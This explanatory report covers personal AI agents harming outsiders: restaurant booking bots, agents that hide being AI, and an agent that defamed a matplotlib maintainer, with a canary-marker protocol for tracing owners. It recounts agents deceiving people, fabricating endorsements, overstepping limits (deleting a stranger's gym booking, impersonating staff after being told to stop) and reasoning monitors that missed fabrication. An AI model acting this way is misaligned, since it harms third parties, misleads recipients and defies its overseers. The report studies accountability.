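Personal agents are easier to hold to account. Publishers often cannot tell whose question sent a bot to their pages, but Resy knew whose account to block, and the block meant that behavior that harmed Resy also hurt the customer. Fees can also give customers a stake in how their agents behave. One Instinct booking ended in a $200 no-show charge, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026).

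### The call to Bouchon Racine

Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers its phone himself from 11 every morning. He recently took a call from a realistic voice that seemed slightly off, and asked whether it was a bot. It said it was "an AI booking process", and Strauss told it never to call again (Faisal, 2026, *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*).

Accounts differ on what happened next. Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026) says the bot refused to accept this and argued with him. The Insider and Faisal report that Strauss found the exchange unsatisfying because the bot did not argue back. The second version is more likely because The Insider quotes Strauss directly.

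None of these accounts identifies the agent or its customer. Muse had only just arrived in Britain, and other agents make calls too. Constantin (2026), in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*, reports that Instinct rings businesses on its own phone and that EU rules now require such callers to say they are not human. Strauss's instruction probably had little effect beyond that one call, because a restaurant has no equivalent of robots.txt for its telephone and would have to tell each customer's agent separately to stop.

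The evidence that restaurants are returning to the telephone comes mainly from two owners. Strauss told The Guardian he would get rid of online booking if he could, which implies that he still has it. Jeremy King, who owns three London restaurants, said he was making them "more analogue" and that diners would find it easier to get a good table by phoning. The call to Strauss suggests that relying on phone bookings will slow agents down but not keep them out.

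Telephone booking also helps people who have connections. Kimberley Coke, whom celebrities pay to find them tables, relies on calls, WhatsApp and her relationships with restaurants, according to Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعيد المطاعم إلى الوراء!*. She warned that large numbers of agents could cause chaos, because a restaurant that takes bookings through an app doesn't know who is coming or whether they will turn up. She may be right, but agents also compete with her business.

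### Twenty tables and a hundred diners

Suppose 100 people each want one of 20 tables that a restaurant releases online at noon. Agents are faster than people, so anyone who uses one gets ahead of those booking by hand, and if agent users outnumber the tables, which of them get a table is down to chance. Suppose also that a person loads the page 10 times while an agent loads it 2,000 times, and that no-shows leave one in ten tables booked by hand empty, compared with two in ten booked by agents.

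| People using agents | Chance of a table with an agent | Chance without one | Page loads | Empty tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 100% | 19% | 2,990 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100% | 11% | 20,900 | 3 |
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 40,800 | 4 |
| 50 | 40% | 0% | 100,500 | 4 |
| 100 | 20% | – | 200,000 | 4 |

The first person to use an agent goes from a 20 percent chance of getting a table to a certainty, and the other 99 people barely notice. When everyone uses an agent, each person's chance is back to 20 percent, but the site handles 200 times as many page loads and two more tables stand empty. Nobody gains by stopping alone, because anyone who goes back to booking by hand has no chance of getting a table.

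These numbers are invented, and the no-show rates matter most. The chef Mike Anthony puts cancellations and no-shows at New York restaurants at 10 to 15 percent a night, according to Exame's *Por que uma mesa em restaurantes virou uma disputa bilionária nos EUA* (2026). The higher rate for agents is based on a complaint by Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the New York steakhouse Golden Steer. *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026) quotes her as saying that AI bookings are the most likely to be canceled and the most likely to contain errors, such as a table for five when two people are coming, but she gave no figures. If agents canceled promptly whenever plans changed, they could reduce no-shows instead.

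Empty tables are costly because restaurants have thin margins. Exame reports that American full-service restaurants made an average profit of 2.8 percent of sales last year, or $5.60 on a $200 dinner. If a party doesn't show up for that dinner and the restaurant saves only $60 on ingredients, it loses $140, which is the profit on 25 such dinners.

Real adoption is probably still low, near the top of the table, where each user gains the most. According to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*, the three companies report almost no use of agents.

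### Why no customer would object

Suppose a table is worth $50 to whoever gets it, and reporting an agent takes trouble the user values at $20. The first user gains $40 from the better odds, and the other diners together lose $40, or about 40 cents each. By the flagging rule, the user would report the agent only if they valued other people's money at least 1.5 times as much as their own. Including the restaurant's expected loss of $14 from a higher chance of a no-show lowers this threshold only to 1.1.

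Once everybody uses agents, the threshold is higher still. A customer who gave up their agent would lose a chance worth $10 and the other diners would gain $10, so the customer would have to value other people's money at three times their own. Customers are no longer better off than they were before agents, but they now need agents to keep up with other diners.

A customer would have much more reason to report the practice if one report could end it for everyone. Their own odds would stay at 20 percent, but the restaurant would save the $280 it loses on the two extra empty tables. The customer would then report it if they valued each dollar the restaurant saved at just over 7 cents. If the report had only a 1 in 100 chance of ending the practice, they would have to value each of those dollars at more than $7.

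Customers also see too little of what the agent does to object to it. According to Al Bayan, Meta says that Muse asks for approval before it buys something or sends an email. A customer who approves a booking this way doesn't learn how many times the agent refreshed the page to find the table.

Journalists who tested agents on scarce goods reacted much as one would expect from the example. The columnist who got the table in California also recommended the method for concert tickets and sneakers, because a bot "may just give you an edge". In *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct*, Kawale (2026) asked his agent for a last-minute seat on an Indian train. The railway's website rejected the agent 30 times, but the agent kept opening new browser sessions and eventually got one of the last 12 tickets in its class. Kawale's concern was that the site could not tell an honest agent from a malicious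 bot.

Diners who fail to get a table cannot tell whether they lost it to a bot or another person. Barmann tried to book a San Francisco restaurant at noon, the moment it released its tables, and a month of reservations was gone in about 90 seconds. He suspects bots, but a few thousand people booking at once could have produced the same result, and the only message he got was that the table was no longer available.

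One customer did object to an agent's resource grab, but in very different circumstances. In August 2026 an Australian man named Andrew asked an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude through the open-source program OpenClaw, to get him into a gym class. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that the agent found it could cancel other people's reservations, removed the first person on a waiting list, and told Andrew he had moved from fourth to third. He asked it to restore the person's place, but it could not. He then had it report the flaw to the gym's software supplier, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*. Nothing suggests that anyone told the person who lost the place.

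Andrew knew what had happened because the agent told him. The harm fell on one particular person, and he gained only one place in a queue. A diner whose agent refreshes a page faster than 99 others has no particular victim to think about. The gym case also matters more for safety because the agent exploited a software flaw to take away something a stranger already had.

### Two laws against automated grabbing

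New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which Resy supported and Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, targets resale. It bars outside reservation services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's tables without a written agreement with the restaurant, with civil penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Restaurants and diners can complain to the state attorney general. There is no well-known case of a penalty. By July 2025, one platform was planning to test the law with AI, according to Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025).

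The federal Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, covers tickets to events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It forbids bypassing the technical controls that sellers use to enforce purchase limits or keep the buying order fair, and knowingly selling tickets obtained that way. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue, but a fan who missed out can only complain to them.

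Enforcement of the BOTS Act has been rare. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases in January 2021 against three New York brokers who bought tickets to resell. They owed about $31 million in penalties but had to pay only $3.7 million. In August 2025 the commission sued another reseller, Key Investment Group, which it accused of using thousands of accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in just over a year.

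Neither law clearly covers an agent that books a table for its own user. The BOTS Act doesn't cover restaurants. For concert tickets, it could apply to a personal agent that evaded a purchase limit or skipped a queue, because the ban on evasion doesn't depend on resale, but fast refreshing alone would probably be legal. Under New York's law, the answer depends on whether the agent's developer counts as a service that promotes or sells reservations. In October, *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026) raised this question. A company that advertises restaurant booking as a feature is closer to being such a service than a diner with a homemade script, but it sells help with booking rather than the reservation itself.

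### The case for booking agents

Booking agents save people from refreshing a screen at noon. They also offer ordinary diners the kind of access that richer ones already buy. The membership service Dorsia charges between $200 and $25,000 a year for access to sought-after tables (Valinsky, 2026, *The restaurant reservation wars show no signs of slowing down*). American Express, which owns Resy, keeps some tables for its Platinum cardholders, The Week reports. Muse, by contrast, is free. If everyone used an equally good agent, a nurse on shift would be as likely to get a table as someone with a concierge.

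But agents differ in quality and availability. Instinct was open only to people with an invitation, and Jackson points out that searching as intensively as the investor's agent did would probably require a premium subscription. Until that changes, agents may replace one privileged group with another.

Restaurants can gain as well. PYMNTS's *OpenTable Reports Diners Reached Through AI Tools Spend 20% More* (2026) reports that OpenTable's links with AI models brought restaurants 17 times as many seated diners as a year earlier. OpenTable has an interest in promoting these links, and the earlier number may have been very small. Resy takes bookings inside ChatGPT and has a similar link with Claude, so it objects to agents that use its service without permission, not to all AI bookings. Like Amazon, Resy has a commercial interest in controlling access, but the investor's 200 requests an hour were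 still a real burden.

A restaurant could remove most of the reward for speed by accepting entries until noon and then drawing 20 names. With one entry per person, each of the 100 diners would have the same 20 percent chance as when everyone used an agent, but the site would handle about 100 page loads instead of 200,000. A deposit would discourage no-shows. Both measures require the restaurant to know that each entry comes from a different person, which is easier when agents book through their customers' own accounts than when resellers create fake ones.

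## Emails and phone calls from agents that do not say they are AI

The agent that phoned Dave Strauss's restaurant said it was an AI only after he asked. Many people never think to ask, and an email gives them even fewer clues. In *My bot pen pal*, Jones (2026) describes how she grew suspicious of a thoughtful reader of her newsletter because his replies arrived within seconds.

Deceptive outreach includes messages in which an agent hides that it is a machine or makes up a relationship or a fact, as well as messages sent to people who never asked for them. An honest unsolicited message is more a nuisance than a lie, but it still takes up strangers' time, and an agent can send thousands. The agent's customer sees the resulting replies and sales, but rarely sees the people who hung up, deleted the message or believed it.

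### What a seller gains by hiding the machine

In a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), more than 6,200 people received sales calls from either human staff or a voice chatbot. The chatbot sold as well as proficient staff when it did not say it was a chatbot. When it disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by almost 80 percent.

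The chatbot followed a tight script and was far simpler than current agents, and people may mind AI callers less now. Still, if disclosure reduced sales by that much, a customer would have little reason to complain that their agent hides that it is an AI. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls and wins 100 sales worth $50 each if it hides that it is an AI, but only 20 if it says so. Hiding it earns the customer an extra $4,000. If being misled costs each person called 50 cents, the total harm is $500. Under the flagging rule, if reporting the agent took $20 worth of effort, the customer would report it only if they valued the recipients' money at more than eight times their own.

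### How a rejection became an endorsement

Models running simulated shops lied to suppliers who did not exist, but the agents in AI Village write to real people. The nonprofit Sage runs this experiment through its AI Digest website. Sage is the customer here because it gives each agent a computer, internet access and an email account, then sets the group a goal.

In late 2025 Sage asked AI agents to reduce global poverty and later to create a popular daily puzzle. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that within two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

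Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International, the only charity to answer, turned it down in separate replies to two agents. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoned that the polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents this was "social proof". In later emails, agents claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable, that a senior director had tested it, and finally that the charity was "deploying globally". Opus 4.1 wrote some of these emails even though its own notes recorded the refusal.

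To promote the puzzle, the agents made up player counts and testimonials from teachers. Most of them wrote accurate emails at first and began inventing things after five to ten. A customer who approved the first few emails and then let the agents continue would mostly have checked accurate ones.

Not every model behaved this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, while GPT-5 sent seven that included made-up endorsements. These numbers are too small to rank the models, and each model ran as a single agent with its own accumulated memory.

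Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the reasoning behind the Claude models' emails, so a monitor that looked only for stated intentions would have missed the false claims about Heifer. The organizers later reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning from across the project. AI Village reported in its review of the year that in 64 of them, about 1 in 1,700, an agent said it would fabricate something and then did so.

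Heifer could not easily have found out that agents were using its name, since the emails went to other organizations. Sage discovered the false claims by examining its own agents' work, and it published what it found because the project's purpose is to study agents. A company selling software would have had less reason to look for false claims and almost no reason to publish them.

### Thank-you notes that programmers called spam

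In December 2025 Sage told the agents to perform random acts of kindness and to count an act only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). Its detailed account, which was written by an AI and carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, says the agents carefully checked that each email had been sent, while few people replied. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, answered "Stop." Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness.

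Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, wrote publicly that he could not remember the last time he was so angry. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's public records to reconstruct what happened. Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes, which reveals the author's email.

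The email to Pike carried the model's name, linked to AI Village and included a notice that he was interacting with an AI system. This openness made it easy to hold someone responsible, although some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. Untraceable messages draw fewer complaints, so complaint counts could make honest senders look worse than dishonest ones.

Sage published its analysis of the 300 emails on November 21, but did not tell the agents to stop emailing strangers until after the December complaints. Adam Binksmith, who helped create AI Village, said the team should probably have made the change during the poverty project. He expected the time people lost to be minimal. Sage had complete records and little money at stake, yet it acted more quickly on complaints from angry recipients than on evidence of false claims.

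Willison thinks no agent should email strangers without a person reviewing the message, regardless of the errors these agents made. Review would probably have caught many of the invented addresses. It is less likely to stop a flattering endorsement, because the reviewer works for the organization that benefits from it.

An agent can easily disclose that it is an AI. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) describes an unsolicited email to the security expert Bruce Schneier from a sender that introduced itself as an autonomous Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. According to Schneier, the agent's rules included not claiming to be human.

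### Luna's job interviews

Andon Labs, the company behind the vending simulations, also runs a real shop in San Francisco. It gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. Good Morning America reported that Luna advertised for staff and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews.

Luna offered some applicants work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It did not always tell them it was an AI unless they asked. Luna said that mentioning this in the job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Observer that in some interviews Luna had chosen not to say it was an AI.

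SFist reports that the shop hired two people, and that Luna did not tell them at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their only boss. When one of them, Felix Johnson, asked whether he would speak to a human during the process, Luna honestly said no. But an applicant had to suspect something before asking that question.

Luna may have been wrong about what deters applicants. Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* describes a field experiment that the economist Brian Jabarian ran with a recruitment firm in the Philippines, in which 78 percent of applicants offered a choice of interviewer chose the AI. However, human recruiters made the hiring decisions, and the applicants were not agreeing to work for an AI.

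If Luna was right, its silence was worse for applicants, because those who would have refused to work for an AI spent time interviewing for a job they did not want. Anyone who was turned down without learning that the interviewer was an AI did not know there was anything to report. The public knows about the concealment largely because Andon Labs studies its agents and talks about their failures.

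Mona, the company's agent running a café in Stockholm, posed as a human employee. It emailed the city's alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a human. After the company told it to stop, it did the same thing under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Andon Labs, the customer in this case, objected even though the deception was meant to help it.

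Mona also sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistaken orders. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, argues that such experiments steal time from people who never agreed to take part.

### Paying people to report unlawful calls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a US law from 1991, gives people a financial reason to act against unwanted calls. It bans most calls to mobile and home phones that use an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent. Recipients can claim $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful, so 10,000 unlawful calls could lead to $5 million in claims even at the lower amount.

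Without the $500 payment the law provides, a person who loses 50 cents' worth of time to a call has no financial reason to spend $20 worth of effort reporting it. With the payment, reporting is worth the effort if the chance of collecting is better than about 4 percent. The law also gives the business a reason to check how its agent makes calls before anybody complains. If 10,000 calls earn the business $20,000, 40 successful claims wipe out the gain.

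In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), according to ABA Banking Journal's *FCC rules that consent is required for AI-generated voices in outbound calls* (2024). The Supreme Court weakened all such rulings in June 2025, when it held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal trial courts must interpret the TCPA for themselves, giving the FCC's view only "appropriate respect".

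A federal appeals court used this freedom in February 2026 to reject the FCC's rule that telemarketers using recorded voices need written consent. Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* explains that the statute requires only "prior express consent". The ruling on AI voices has firmer support because the statute mentions an artificial voice. But courts may read the law as people understood it in 1991. National Law Review's *Text Messages and the TCPA* reports that another appeals court did so in July 2026 when it decided that text messages were not telephone calls under the law's do-not-call provisions, while a court covering the western states has treated texts as calls. A company could similarly argue that Congress was thinking of recordings, not machines that hold conversations.

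Lawyers still treat the 2024 ruling as good guidance. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) advised companies that they still need consent, and National Law Review's *PRERECORDED PROBLEM* warned in October 2026 that calls with AI voices can break the law even without an automatic dialer. The case behind that warning involved alleged recordings, so it does not settle how a court would treat a conversational agent. Agents could also make violations harder to prove. The plaintiff in that case got his claim to a jury by testifying that he had received identical-sounding calls, but an agent can word every call differently.

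The TCPA would probably not have helped Luna's applicants, because giving an employer a phone number usually counts as consent to be called. The law's requirement of permission to call does not cover honesty during the call. Its ban on artificial voices also generally excludes business landlines, so an American restaurant that received a call like the one Strauss received could have no claim.

### What disclosure laws leave out

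Email recipients have much weaker rights than call recipients. The federal CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers sue, but not ordinary recipients. Laws in Europe and California require some AI systems to identify themselves as AI.

| Law | Main requirement | What a recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| TCPA | Get consent before calling with an artificial voice | Sue for $500 to $1,500 a call |
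| CAN-SPAM Act | Use honest sender details and subject lines in commercial email, and let people opt out | Complain to the authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Build AI systems so that the people they deal with know they are AI, unless it is obvious | Complain to a national authority |
| California's 2018 bot law | Do not use a bot online to mislead people about its identity in order to win a sale or a vote | Complain to the authorities |

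The EU's disclosure requirement took effect in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. It applies mainly to the system's developer, and the business that uses the system has no matching general duty to tell people that a caller is an AI. This makes sense where the developer controls how the agent introduces itself, but it is less effective if the business can instruct the agent to pose as an employee.

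The EU requirement also doesn't ban unsolicited messages or invented endorsements. Pike's email would have satisfied it, because it said plainly that it came from an AI. An agent could disclose that it is an AI and still lie about Heifer. Advertising and fraud laws may cover the lie, but a recipient has to discover it first.

California's bot law may not cover Luna's interviews, because they took place by phone and concerned a job. A newer California rule requires callers to disclose AI-generated voices in prerecorded messages, but it may not apply to live conversations. The state also lets people claim $1,000 for a commercial email with misleading sender details or a misleading subject line, but not for a false endorsement in the body of the email.

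### When complaining becomes a business

A payment large enough to make people report violations can also attract lawsuits over harmless calls. Radley Bradford gave his phone number to a pest-control company, which made recorded calls to him about renewing his inspections. He agreed to the renewals, then sued for $1,500 for each of 24 calls, a total of $36,000, and sought millions more for other customers. This was the case in which the appeals court rejected the rule on written consent, so Bradford lost.

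Courts can discourage such suits by interpreting consent broadly, but doing so also makes it riskier to investigate a caller. David Tom answered "Yes" to marketing texts and later said he had feigned interest to find out who was sending them. In August 2026 a court dismissed his lawsuit because he had consented, according to Mondaq's *TCPA Tracker* (2026). Someone who plays along with an unidentified agent to learn which business it works for could lose a claim the same way.

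Rose-Smith (2026) reports in *Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) And Mini-TCPAs* that Congress and the FCC have shown little interest in expanding the TCPA, while states have been passing broader versions of their own. States could reduce the penalty for callers that identify themselves as AI at the start of the call. The TCPA's penalty is a flat $500, so a business that has already decided to call without consent has no extra reason to disclose that the caller is an AI.

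## An agent that attacked a software maintainer, and how an owner can be traced

The email that angered Rob Pike linked to the project behind it, so he could see where it came from. In February 2026 an agent did more harm to another programmer, Scott Shambaugh, who had no way to find out who was running it. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the free software also used in the gym-booking case. Its owner, the person who set it up, was also its only customer.

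### A rejected code change

Shambaugh tells the story in four blog posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers review the changes that outsiders propose to the code. Coding agents had brought a surge of poor proposals, so matplotlib required each new proposal to involve a human who understood the code.

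On February 10 the agent proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent. *First Open Source Contribution*, a post on the agent's own blog (Rathbun, 2026), says it had first replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files without checking them, and the automated tests failed almost immediately. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves the opening of the proposal, which the agent had narrowed to cases it described as safe. The agent cited speed gains of 24 and 36 percent, or 7 to 9 millionths of a second each time the function runs.

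Shambaugh had found this improvement himself and measured the gains. In his second post, he explains that he wrote it up as an exercise for new programmers, which took longer than making the change would have. He closed the agent's proposal because the agent's website described it as an AI.

The agent responded with a 1,100-word blog article accusing him of prejudice and attributing his decision to insecurity and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom". It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. The agent then posted a link to the article under the rejected proposal and told him that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib (Willison, 2026). In a second article, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later apologized, but the first article stayed online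 and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects.

The attack did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile. The agent's article did persuade some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, and most of those appeared where someone had linked directly to the article. They are therefore better evidence of how persuasive the article was on its own than of what people thought once they knew the facts.

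### How closely the owner watched

A reader named Robert Lehmann showed Shambaugh how to reconstruct the agent's activity from public records on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. In his third post, Shambaugh reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the article eight hours in. No single person works like that, so software was almost certainly operating the account, though the agent's owner could have sent it instructions during that time.

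The owner kept the agent running for six days after the article appeared, then contacted Shambaugh anonymously in a message he quotes in his fourth post. The owner called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and propose the fixes, and to set its own reminders to check for replies. They had also told it to blog about its work, so that they could read about it there instead of receiving messages.

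Most of the owner's messages were a few words long, such as "any blog updates?" When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the owner's only response, by their own account, was "you should act more professional".

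The owner supervised the agent mainly through the blog, which is where the agent published the attack. Even an owner who read every post would have learned of the article no sooner than Shambaugh did. The owner could have stopped it only by reading drafts, which is the kind of work the arrangement was meant to avoid.

The agent's personality came from a text file that both the owner and the agent could edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not let anyone intimidate it. It also prohibited being an asshole or leaking private information, and allowed everything else. The owner did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added or changed.

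Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20 percent chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was posing as an agent. He cites the speed of the work, the agent's apology and the absence of further attacks as evidence for the first possibility. The evidence against it is that the owner is anonymous, offered only a half-hearted apology and may have made up the personality file. The speed and the 59 hours are strong evidence against a human writer, but they barely help to distinguish an undirected agent from an instructed one, because an agent given a one-line order would have left the same trace. Willison found it plausible that an OpenClaw agent would do this on its own, but noted that an owner can easily prompt one to do it.

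### An owner with little to gain

Attacking a maintainer earned this owner almost nothing, whereas a shop owner can make money when an agent lies to a supplier. In *About MJ Rathbun*, the agent said it was exploring ways to earn cryptocurrency to pay for its use of AI models, but there is no sign that it earned any. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading widely, but Shambaugh thinks outsiders probably did it.

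Suppose the article did Shambaugh $2,000 worth of harm in lost time and distress, the owner neither gained nor lost by it, and taking it down would have required $20 worth of effort. Under the flagging rule, an owner who saw the article would act if they valued a stranger's dollar at more than 1 cent of their own money. In the example of the supplier's discount, the threshold was $1.05. Customer review should therefore catch this kind of misconduct easily if the customer looks.

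The owner's failure to look explains how the article was published, but not the owner's delay over the next six days, because by then the agent had told the owner that people were angry. Shambaugh suspects that the owner was too interested in the experiment to end it. If continuing was worth $500 to the owner, the threshold rises from 1 cent to 26 cents, which is still far below the threshold for a profitable lie. Fear of a defamation claim is a weaker explanation for the delay, because the owner could have deleted the article without confessing, though it may explain why the owner stayed anonymous.

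Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. The owner then deleted the virtual machine and server that the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). That stopped the agent, but it probably also destroyed the history of its personality file. Shambaugh had asked to see that history, which could have shown who wrote the file's most combative lines.

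A second AI error occurred when the news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that Shambaugh had never written or said. After he pointed this out publicly, the site admitted that the quotations came from an AI tool and withdrew the article, and the reporter responsible apologized. Shambaugh regards this as accountability working properly, because readers knew whom to blame, whereas for the agent's article they had only a made-up name.

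### Why neither side can make the link alone

Shambaugh wrote that finding out whose computer an OpenClaw agent runs on is impossible in practice. That is true for a volunteer with a web browser, but investigators can already trace individual offenders through platform records, payments and court orders, as Chocron and colleagues point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* However, each case requires a separate investigation across several organizations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

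The victim and the model's developer each hold half of the evidence. The victim sees the act, its time and the account used. The developer keeps logs that tie each use of its model to a customer's account, but it doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere with the model's output. If someone complains that an agent has defamed somebody on GitHub, the developer has little to search for in its logs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies investigated separately, and Hugging Face learned whose agents they were only when the companies compared findings.

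Shambaugh used a small version of the solution himself. He asked anyone who claimed to own the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A matching key would show that the person who sent it also controlled the account. This test works only if the owner cooperates, but Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make a similar link without the owner's cooperation.

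### How the marker protocol works

Their protocol has four steps:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body places a distinctive marker, which the researchers call a canary, in text that the agent is about to read.
2. The body notes when the agent read the text. It sends the developer the marker and a short window of time around that moment.
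3. The developer searches its logs for sessions in the window whose input contains the marker.
4. The search produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. After reviewing it, the developer can warn the owner, suspend the account or pass the details on through a legal process.

If the body doesn't know whose model the agent uses, it asks every participating developer. That would have mattered with Rathbun, whose owner switched between models from several companies.

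An agent that accepts messages is the easiest to mark, because the body can write to it. If an agent chooses its own targets, the body has to predict where it will go next and leave markers there. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the markers and the search finds nothing, but it does not implicate anyone else.

Rathbun checked GitHub for replies, so a reply containing an invented reference number would probably have reached its model. But GitHub threads are public, and other people's AI tools could have read the same number. Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the case, and those sessions might have matched too. Any text that is long and unusual enough can serve as a marker, including the comment in which he closed the proposal. That comment might have worked better, because the developer would search only sessions from after he posted it and before the agent's article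 appeared, when few outsiders had reason to read the thread. The researchers didn't test the protocol on a public page with other readers, so its accuracy there is unknown.

### Exact text and meaning

The simplest marker is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a message to a customer service agent. The developer searches for the same sequence of characters or tokens. The search is fast and very precise, but ordinary processing can change the string and prevent a match. A phone agent may mishear the code, and a browsing agent may summarize a page before the model sees it.

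A marker can also consist of meaning, style or structure, which usually survive a summary. For example, a caller might sound angry and keep returning to one topic, or a web page might follow the layout of a library catalog. The developer can find such a marker by running a small classifier over each session's text or over a record of the model's internal activity.

One such property identifies nobody, because many sessions contain angry callers. The authorized body therefore draws several properties at random from a list and plants them all. The developer counts how many of them each session contains, and a session matches if the count reaches a set minimum. Suppose that each property occurs in 10 percent of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. A search for one property would match 10 percent of innocent sessions. A search for five, with at least three required, would match

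10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or fewer than 1 percent. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five of the properties turn up.

### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. They generated 200,000 conversations between users and an assistant, each 12 turns long. They inserted markers into 10,000 real web pages from a public archive. They also had an agent attempt 15 security exercises, in which it had to break into a practice website and find a hidden code.

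Exact-text markers worked almost perfectly. The search recovered every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a practice website's responses. On ordinary web pages, success depended on whether the marker reached the model. In the published results, simple text-extraction tools kept nearly all of the visible markers, and each of those markers got through more than 60 percent of the time when a language model extracted the text instead.

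Markers based on meaning were also detected in most of the sessions that contained them, but there were false matches. Each row of the table covers five properties that the researchers had planted.

| Setting | Properties required for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Unmarked sessions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
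| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | about 200,000 |
| Security exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

Even a small percentage of false matches is a problem, because a developer searches many innocent sessions to find one guilty one. If 10,000 sessions were active in the window, the conversation search would return about 150 innocent sessions along with the right one, and the web search would return more than 1,000. Requiring all five properties on web pages cuts the false matches to 2.0 percent, or about 200 sessions, but then the search misses the right session about one time in seven. A meaning-based marker therefore gives the developer a shortlist to investigate, but falls well short of proof against any one account.

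Repeating the exercise would shorten the list of sessions. If the agent came back and read a second set of properties, only about two of the 150 innocent sessions would match again by chance, while the right one would have a 93 percent chance of matching both times. This assumes that the two rounds are independent, but in practice a session that happens to contain many of the listed properties is more likely to match twice. Planting more properties also helps. With nine planted and four required for a match, the search found 99.4 percent of the marked conversations.

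The detection rate for security exercises comes from only 28 marked sessions, and the researchers chose the detector's sensitivity for that test after seeing how different settings performed. In the web and security tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones. Longer text gives a detector more to find, so length may explain part of the apparent success. The conversations were synthetic, and no developer ran the search on its real logs.

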